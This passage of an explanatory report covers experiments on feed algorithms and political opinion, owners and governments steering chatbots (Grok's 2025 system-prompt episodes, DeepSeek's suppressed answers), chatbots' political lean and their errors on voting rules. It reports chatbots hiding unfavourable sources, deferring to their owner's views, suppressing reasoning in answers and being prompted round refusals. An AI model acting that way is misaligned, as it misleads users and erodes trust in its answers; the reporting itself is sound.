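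This design contains two experiments. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, it measures what happens when the algorithm is switched off, as the Meta trial did. Among people who started on the chronological feed, it measures what happens when the algorithm is switched on. The survey results, in per cent, differ sharply between the two:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
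|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It raised the share who found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and lowered the share with a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, by 7.4 points. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

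Switching on the feed algorithm shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. The shifts on the three individual topics ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations.

The last three columns of the table are similar, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm's influence appears within weeks and then persists. But the comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

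### Why might switching it off change nothing?

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm affects opinions partly by changing whom people follow. Users follow some of the unfamiliar accounts it shows them, and they still see posts from those accounts if they later return to the chronological feed.

The researchers collected up to 100 posts from each feed of the participants who installed a browser extension, and had a language model label them. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts also made up slightly more of the algorithmic feed, at 33.0 per cent compared with 32.0, and were about twice as common as conservative posts in both. The feeds differed more in the kinds of account they showed. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent in the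 algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed changed whom they followed. Among roughly 550 chronological users whose follow lists the researchers could examine, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The increase in activist accounts followed came entirely from conservative ones. These changes would also affect what people saw if they used the chronological feed. Conservative accounts' share of posts there would be 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the summer on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not, although few participants supplied these data and the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 15.

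This mechanism could reconcile the experiment with the Meta trial's null result. If years of ranking had already shaped whom Facebook's users followed and befriended, they would have seen much of the same material after switching to a chronological feed. This explanation remains untested on Facebook because the Meta trial only moved people away from the algorithm and had no group that switched it on.

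Other explanations are possible, since the effects were small and appeared in a group of only about 1,200 people. Allowing for chance, the rise in Republican priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The group that switched the algorithm off was three times larger, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why it showed no effect.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. People on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default, and were older, more often white and more often college-educated than the rest. They may react to an algorithm differently for reasons that surveys don't record, such as a stronger wish to control what they read. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that unmeasured traits could contribute to it. Because the algorithmic feed is the default, many of these people had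 presumably used it before, so the trial may not have captured their first encounter with it.

The effect of switching the algorithm on is better established than the explanation for the asymmetry, because participants who started on the chronological feed were randomly assigned to switch or stay. However, participants knew which feed they were on, and most of the evidence that they stuck to it is self-reported.

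The result also comes from only one platform and one summer. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues that the algorithm promoted posts likely to engage people, and that in this setting those posts were more conservative (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). By his account, an algorithm with the same goal could favour the left in another country, and the opinion shift need not reflect the owner's intentions.

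Even the direction of an effect may vary with the date. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what a chronological feed would have done over many months. In this simulation, the chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months. The simulation does not directly measure opinions, but it is a reason not to treat seven weeks in 2023 as typical.

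### Hostile posts and feelings towards the other party

Switching between feeds changes the topics, sources and tone of posts all at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feed before they saw it.

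A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with no changes to the feed, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

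Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. That comparison depends as much on how slowly polarization has risen as on how strongly the feed acts, so it makes a change of about two degrees sound large.

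Both results are only just distinguishable from chance, since the warming could be as small as 0.15 degrees and the cooling as small as 0.17. But the effects went in opposite directions, as the theory predicted. Most participants also said they had noticed no effect of the extension, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but had gone by the time of that survey.

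Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts affected feelings towards political opponents, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's algorithm on affective polarization. The size of the change in content probably matters. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91 per cent of hostile posts from participants' feeds. Switching to a chronological feed is a milder treatment, because the accounts people follow also post hostile material. Milli and colleagues' audit found more hostility in Twitter's engagement-based feed, but the difference was modest. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because hostile posts can worsen feelings towards opponents even if the extra amount the algorithm supplies may be too small to have a detectable effect after seven weeks.

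This result may not hold for all users, because the sample included only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. In this group, removing hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, although reposts and likes were lower. An operator might therefore be able to reduce hostility at little commercial cost, but a larger trial would be needed to confirm this.

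### Leaving Facebook altogether

People paid to deactivate their accounts lose friends' posts, groups and adverts as well as the algorithmic feed. If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, deactivating should change opinions more than switching to a chronological feed. The evidence for this is mixed.

In a trial before the 2018 American midterm elections, giving up Facebook for a month reduced people's polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered the treatment group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the control group $25 to stay off for one. This time the effects on polarization, trust in the election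 and turnout were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Leaving Facebook changed people's knowledge more than their opinions. Those who left scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on questions about recent news. They may also have believed fewer false stories, although that result was not statistically significant. Some users, then, had been getting news from Facebook and did not replace it with other sources.

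Results from other countries differ again. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, describe a 2019 trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, held during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook became more polarized against other ethnic groups, perhaps because they missed expressions of regret from members of those groups and talked mainly to their own. In a trial of their own, with 2,246 French voters during the 2022 presidential election, Arceneaux and colleagues found that people who left Facebook had less political knowledge but showed no change in polarization. However, only a little over a third of the people paid to leave reported not checking Facebook at all, which would weaken any effect. Pooling the trials, the team estimates that leaving Facebook has an average effect on polarization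 of about zero.

Side by side, the experiments differ as much in what they changed as in what they found:

| Platform and year | What changed | Participants | Length | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | Consenting US users | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | During the election campaign | No measurable change |
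| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Untrustworthy sources removed | Almost 16,000 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | About 3,760 | 7 weeks | No measurable change |
| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party |
| X, 2024 | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to other party |
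| Facebook, 2018 | Account deactivated | 2,897 | 1 month | 0.10 SD less issue polarization |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Account deactivated | 35,442 | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
| Facebook, France, 2022 | Account deactivated | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | No change in polarization |

Small samples cannot explain all of the null results. Allcott and colleagues could rule out any fall in Trump's favourability of more than 0.03 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, which is a quarter of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. But the two studies measured different outcomes. Most Americans had a firm opinion of Trump by the autumn of 2020, while views about which issues matter most, or about a foreign war, may be easier to change. Measures of polarization can also miss a shift like the one on X, because the gap between the parties' supporters stays the same if both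 move equally far to the right.

### What experiments on individuals cannot measure

Like the Twitter audit, these trials cannot detect a change that reaches both the treatment and control groups. If an algorithm changes how politicians and journalists behave, that change affects both groups, because they hear the same politicians, read the same newspapers and choose between the same candidates.

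A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that a person's opinion on a 100-point scale is

*Y* = *a* + *bD* + *cS*,

where *D* is 1 if she uses the algorithmic feed and 0 if she does not, and *S* is the share of the population that uses it. The term *b* is the direct effect of her own feed. The term *c* is the effect of living in a society where everyone else's feed works that way, whether or not she uses one. An experiment on a few thousand people changes *D* for them but leaves *S* almost untouched, so it measures only *b*. If a whole country moved from chronological to algorithmic feeds, the average opinion would change by *b* + *c*.

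If *b* is 1 point and *c* is 3, a perfectly run trial will measure an effect of 1 point when the true national effect is 4. If *b* is zero, the trial will measure no effect, but the national average will still move by 3 points. The trial result can also be larger than the national effect, because journalists might correct the claims that a feed spreads, or opponents might organise against them. If *b* is 1 and *c* is −1, a trial will detect a real effect on users even though the national average has not changed.

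There are reasons to think *c* is not zero. The European parties that told Facebook's staff they had changed their messages to suit the algorithm were describing such an effect. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes a similar point about X in comments for Science Media Centre Spain. Only about a fifth of American adults use X, but journalists and politicians are among them, and they carry what they see there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. Allcott and colleagues likewise warn that if many people left Facebook at once, media outlets might change what they cover. None of the experiments in the table measured what politicians or the media produced, so they give no estimate of *c*.

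Smaller spillovers occur between users. When someone in the treatment group talks about politics with a friend in the control group, the difference between them shrinks. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying whole groups of friends to leave together, which would capture some of these spillovers. Estimating *c* itself would require comparing whole towns or countries whose feeds changed at different times. An operator could arrange that by introducing a new ranking in one region before another. Outsiders usually have to rely on changes that happened for other reasons, such as the gradual spread of fast mobile internet. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on the political effects of internet access and social media as strong evidence of harm, but such research measures the overall effect of being online and cannot isolate the effect of how posts are ranked.

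## Can an owner or a government steer a platform's AI towards its own politics?

A 2023 experiment found that X's feed algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, but could not show whether anyone at the company had intended this. An owner or a government that wants to promote its politics through an AI system can do so in several ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to detect than others.

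### The levers

A chatbot begins as a language model, which learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of documents. The company can tilt the model through its choice of documents. People, or other AI systems, then rate sample answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the rating guidelines favour one side's arguments, the model's answers will too. The operator then adds a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. Many chatbots also search the web before replying, and the operator can influence where they look and which sites they trust. In feeds and search engines, the operator can change the ranking weights and set special rules for particular accounts or sites.

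| Lever | What the operator can change | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The documents the model learns from | Usually only the resulting answers |
| Ratings | Which sample answers score highly | Guidelines, if the company publishes them |
| System prompt | Instructions for every conversation | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it |
| Sources at answer time | Where the chatbot searches and what it trusts | Links and search terms, if the chatbot displays them |
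| Ranking weights | What counts in a score, and exceptions for some accounts | Published code, and comparisons between feeds |

Rewriting a system prompt is quick and easy because it needs no retraining, but it leaves a text that somebody may find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems. Changing a model's training takes more work and leaves no such text. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI disclosed little about its training data or methods even after it began publishing prompts.

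### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions in public on X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone and Musk was not involved. The company removed it once users objected.

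Somebody wrote that line on purpose, and it kept unfavourable evidence about the owner and his political ally from users who had asked for it. That is a conflict of interest even if Babuschkin's account is true, because an employee can serve the owner's interests without an order by guessing what he would like. It remains unclear whether Musk was involved, since the evidence that he wasn't is the company's word and the quick reversal.

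On 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. xAI said somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reports that the company called this a violation of its policies and values. xAI promised to publish its prompts and add checks, but it did not name the person responsible. In July, members of Congress were still asking what those checks were (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

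It is unclear whether this episode was a case of an owner steering the AI towards his own politics. The change was deliberate, and its subject suggests that whoever made it shared Musk's concerns or wanted to please him. But an owner trying to persuade people would be unlikely to want the topic to appear in unrelated replies, and nothing public shows who approved the change, if anyone did.

The July episode began with an overhaul of Grok. According to PolitiFact, Musk had promised one for weeks, accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Users soon complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called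 itself "MechaHitler".

xAI said an update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company experimented with the prompt and traced the posts to a few lines that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

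The rightward instructions were deliberate, but the antisemitic posts look like a specification failure. They embarrassed xAI, which took the chatbot offline and apologised. The explanation is plausible, because Facebook's 2018 target had similar side effects, but outsiders cannot fully confirm it. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the sentence about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. He also quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the posts, because similar changes do not make other models racist. If Bicking is right, weak safety training also contributed.

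Days later, users of the new Grok 4 saw it searching for Musk's views. Willison (2025) describes a test that asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". In a test reported by AFP and carried by SpaceDaily, Grok was asked about the New York mayoral election and warned that proposals by the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, could conflict with Musk's vision. AFP found that most of Grok's answers did not mention Musk.

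Willison found no instruction in the system prompt or the search tool's description to consult Musk. He suggested that asking for Grok's own opinion led the model to look for its owner's. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. xAI gave the same explanation on 15 July and added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. This was probably a specification failure, although outsiders cannot inspect the training to check for a cause that xAI did not mention. Even if nobody planned it, a voter would still have received advice shaped by the owner's politics.

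The best evidence of deliberate steering is a change in one of Grok's answers. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the answer became "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of his.

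To test whether such changes formed a pattern, New York Times reporters put 41 questions from a political survey to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. An owner can therefore change the general direction of a chatbot's answers with a few lines of text, without controlling each one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

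Whether this steering is a conflict of interest depends partly on what users expect. xAI has promised political neutrality, so users who rely on that promise don't get what they expect. But in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson promotes Grok 4.20 as different from rivals that supposedly suffer from a "woke mind virus". If users choose it for that reason, any harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people.

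### Did X boost Musk's own posts?

There is strong evidence that Twitter boosted its owner's posts in February 2023. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on internal documents and interviews, reports that Musk was angry that a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden had about 29 million views and his own only 9.1 million. About 80 people worked on the problem. They exempted his posts from the usual filters and multiplied their ranking scores by 1,000. Some engineers also believed that a fault had been halving his reach. In Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), Musk denies that his posts were boosted above normal levels, though he admits to a brief bug.

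Outside data support the report. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that views of Musk's posts rose to about four standard deviations above their level in early February, while Biden's showed no such rise. The chance that a viewer would like one of Musk's posts did not change, so the rise in views did not happen because his posts had become more appealing.

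Milli and colleagues' audit happened to cover those weeks, and it found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to compare 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning users. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 users and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. For Biden's official account, the numbers were 74 and 68.

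Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility from the algorithm. That advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for verification, posting style (including how agitating the posts were) and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. The algorithm may therefore have had no rule favouring the right. But controlling for Musk's replies and reposts also hides one way an owner can exercise political influence. If Musk mainly engages with right-wing accounts, and his engagement makes them more visible, his politics affect the feed even if the code contains no partisan rule.

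The right's advantage also predates Musk. Under earlier management, Twitter's own researchers found in a trial with about two million users, cited by Efstratiou and colleagues, that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined the 2022 midterm elections, just before Musk's changes, and found that the algorithm's effects were small compared with the differences between the networks users followed.

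The claims about the 2024 election are weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) searched for a date when engagement with Musk's account jumped, and found one around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. They compared the change in his figures with the change for other prominent accounts, a method called difference-in-differences. His views rose by 138 per cent, against 57 per cent for the others, and his likes by 186 per cent, against 130. According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), views of Musk's posts rose by about 6.4 million more than views of other accounts' posts.

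This method isolates a change in the algorithm only if Musk's audience would otherwise have grown in step with everyone else's. That is doubtful, because a gunman tried to kill Trump the same day and an endorsement from X's owner was itself news. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, never mentions the assassination attempt. The second part of the study compared Democratic politicians with mostly right-wing commentators, using only ten accounts in total. It found extra views for Republican accounts but no clear partisan difference in reposts.

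The test that Gravino and colleagues used for 2023 gives mixed results here. Musk's likes grew faster than his views, so his likes per view rose by about a fifth (2.86 ÷ 2.38 ≈ 1.20), which suggests that viewers had become more interested. But likes per view rose by nearly a half for the comparison accounts (2.30 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 1.46). Relative to those accounts, Musk therefore gained more in views than in likes. A boost would have this effect, but so would a larger and less devoted audience.

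Test accounts also do not settle whether X boosted Musk in 2024. Fortune (2024) created 12 accounts that did not follow him, and all of them received his posts within two sessions. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 accounts and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from recommendations of accounts that the test users did not follow. New accounts have little history on which to base recommendations, so X may simply show them popular people, and Musk had more than 200 million followers. X's public code could not settle the question because X had not updated it since July 2023.

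### How much could a biased search engine do?

Nobody has comparable evidence of a search engine's owner intervening for a candidate, but experiments have tested what such an intervention could achieve. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015). Participants read about two or more candidates, said how they would vote, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then said again how they would vote. Everyone could reach the same pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first.

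Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. The percentage is relative to the candidate's initial support, so if 50 of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate, a 20 per cent increase brings the number to 60. That is a gain of 10 percentage points among undecided voters and much less in the whole electorate.

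In four of the experiments, Americans judged candidates from an Australian election they knew little about, with no friends, adverts or newspapers to contradict the search results. The effect was smaller in India, where participants were choosing in a real campaign. Each experiment lasted a single session, so the five cannot show how much of the shift would last until polling day. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, denied that the company had ever re-ranked results to manipulate opinion. In later research on actual Google searches, Robertson and other colleagues found that users engaged with more partisan news than the search engine showed them. The 2015 experiments are good evidence that the order of results can influence people who have little other information, but not that Google has exploited this.

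### Governments that set the terms

An operator also answers to governments, and some make political demands of it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning that the Chinese model DeepSeek displays with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. The answers often omitted or softened material on government accountability and civic mobilisation that had appeared in the reasoning.

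This creates a conflict of interest when a user asks about a protest, because the operator serves the state, willingly or not. The audit cannot show which officials or engineers caused each omission, but the law makes the general intention unusually clear. Any suppression that DeepSeek's models learned in training can also reach other countries, because anyone can download the models. People who download them can also retrain them to correct it. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained one of the models to answer questions that the original avoided.

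The American government has used its buying power instead. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a company that breaks its contract may have to pay for the model's removal. The order does not regulate chatbots sold to the public, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might change it for everyone.

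A buyer may reasonably ask for neutral software, and the order lets companies comply partly by disclosing their instructions. But the order singles out "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, so the administration's definition of neutrality reflects its own politics. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to err towards the administration's views. There is little sign so far that this has happened on a large scale, since most leading models still leaned left in mid-2026.

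### Do the other chatbots lean left?

Musk and Trump both justify their interventions by saying that rival chatbots are biased against conservatives, and independent tests give that complaint some support. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models about disputed American policies, and a reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The results, in per cent, come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

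| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7 | 0 | 93 |

OpenAI's single right-leaning answer was 3 per cent of its total, so the test had only 30 to 40 questions. Answers were limited to 30 words, which left little room for a second view. One reporter's judgment of what counts as left or right is also open to dispute, and presenting both sides is not always right, since some political claims are false. Still, chance cannot plausibly explain a ratio like OpenAI's.

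The lean need not be intentional. Gab, a right-wing social network, built Arya on what it calls conservative principles, but the model still leans left, which Gab would consider a specification failure. DeepSeek's model leans the same way, though its Chinese developers have no obvious reason to favour American Democrats. Similar slants in models with such different owners suggest a common cause, such as the text they learn from or the way companies rate answers. The lean disadvantages conservative users whether or not it is intended, but finding it in OpenAI's models does not show that OpenAI has a plan like Musk's.

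OpenAI, by contrast, told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. But that is a share of all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. The method OpenAI published in October 2025 used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions, and one of the company's own models graded the answers.

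Anthropic's test, from November 2025, gave chatbots 1,350 pairs of requests, such as essays for and against the same policy, and measured whether they helped both sides equally well. Anthropic's Claude graded the answers and rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs, behind Grok 4 at 96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97, and ahead of GPT-5 at 89. Anthropic published the test and repeated the grading with other models, which makes the results easier to check, but a grader trained on text similar to the chatbots' may share the lean it is supposed to detect. The test also measures something different from the Post's, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still give only one side's arguments when someone asks an open question.

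A test of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections suggests that the causes differ between companies. The design studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces and told each one to name one candidate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI considers testing the apps fairer, but Parikh said simple prompts could get round their refusals.

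Parikh then switched off web search for 30 races. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 24 and the Republican in one, while Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. GPT's preference therefore seems to come from its training, and Grok's mainly from its searches. Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers and X in 41 per cent. GPT often cited the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which have content partnerships with OpenAI, so commercial deals as well as politics may influence which sources a chatbot uses.

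### Can exposure and competition restrain owners?

Public exposure has had quick results. xAI withdrew its February instruction after users found it, and the May scandal led it to publish its prompts. In February 2023, the hashtag #BlockElon became Twitter's top trend, and many people who used it stopped reposting Musk. Iyer reports that more than 700,000 users moved to the rival network Bluesky in the weeks around the 2024 election. That is a small number compared with Musk's own following.

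But most of these interventions were conspicuous. Users noticed the South African replies because they were absurd. A mild preference across thousands of ordinary answers would be much harder to spot. In the Convovo study, every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for roughly 900 words of instructions, though the hidden text may be harmless. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns of subtle manipulation and urges governments to consider requiring companies to publish their prompts. Such a rule would have exposed the February instruction, but not Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions.

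Conservatives who distrust ChatGPT benefit from having an alternative. But competition does not necessarily make chatbots more neutral, because a company can win customers by promising a political slant. Grok and GPT recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of Convovo's races, so voters choosing between them had conflicting rather than balanced advice. Competition offers even less protection in China, because domestic companies must follow the same censorship rules and the authorities block the leading foreign chatbots.

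## How reliable are chatbots for voters who ask about an election?

Voters who ask a chatbot for a deadline usually do not know it, so they cannot easily recognise a wrong answer. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania. The chatbot gave election day as the last day to request a postal ballot. The real deadline was a week earlier, according to the news agency AFP.

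A voter who followed that answer would have missed the chance to vote by post, with almost no harm to Google. Google would learn of the mistake only if the voter traced it to the chatbot and complained. Google gains nothing from a wrong date, so this kind of error is usually a specification failure rather than a conflict of interest. But because the voter suffers most of the harm, the operator has only a weak incentive to prevent it.

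Estimates of how many voters run this risk depend on how the question is worded. An Arabic news report, Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("American study"), says that 8 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. AFP reports a much higher figure, two in five, from a survey that asked about "AI tools". Some of its respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries above search results, which 60 per cent of American adults say they read.

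### Mistakes about how to vote

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judge five models' answers to 26 questions that a voter might ask. They found more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which is legal nowhere in the United States. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that four of the five models wrongly answered that Nevada would stop registering voters weeks before election day.

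Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still made mistakes about voting rules in 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models that June on election procedures in ten states. The researchers asked each model 15 ordinary and 5 loaded questions per state, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, and analysts then compared the chatbots' answers with it.

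In English, 71 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were correct on the main point but left out something a voter might need, 6 per cent were outdated and 6 per cent were wrong in other ways. ISD counts only the last two groups, 12 per cent of answers, as potentially seriously misleading. But under its coding rules, an answer counted as incomplete only if someone following it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away.

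A change in the law led chatbots to make errors about Arizona. Voters there can confirm their identity if officials cannot match the signature on a postal ballot. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election, but for 2026 the law allowed five calendar days. A voter who trusted those models could have waited until Tuesday 10 November and missed the actual deadline, Sunday the 8th. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find online. In North Carolina, by contrast, the models' rates of complete and accurate answers ranged from 27 to 87 per cent, which suggests that some models were less capable.

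Spanish speakers got worse answers. Only 55 per cent were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points lower than in English, and most of the gap came from omissions. For questions about whether the user could vote by post, the rate fell from 77 per cent in English to 42 per cent in Spanish. Among answers without a linked source, only about a third were complete across both languages, and fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish.

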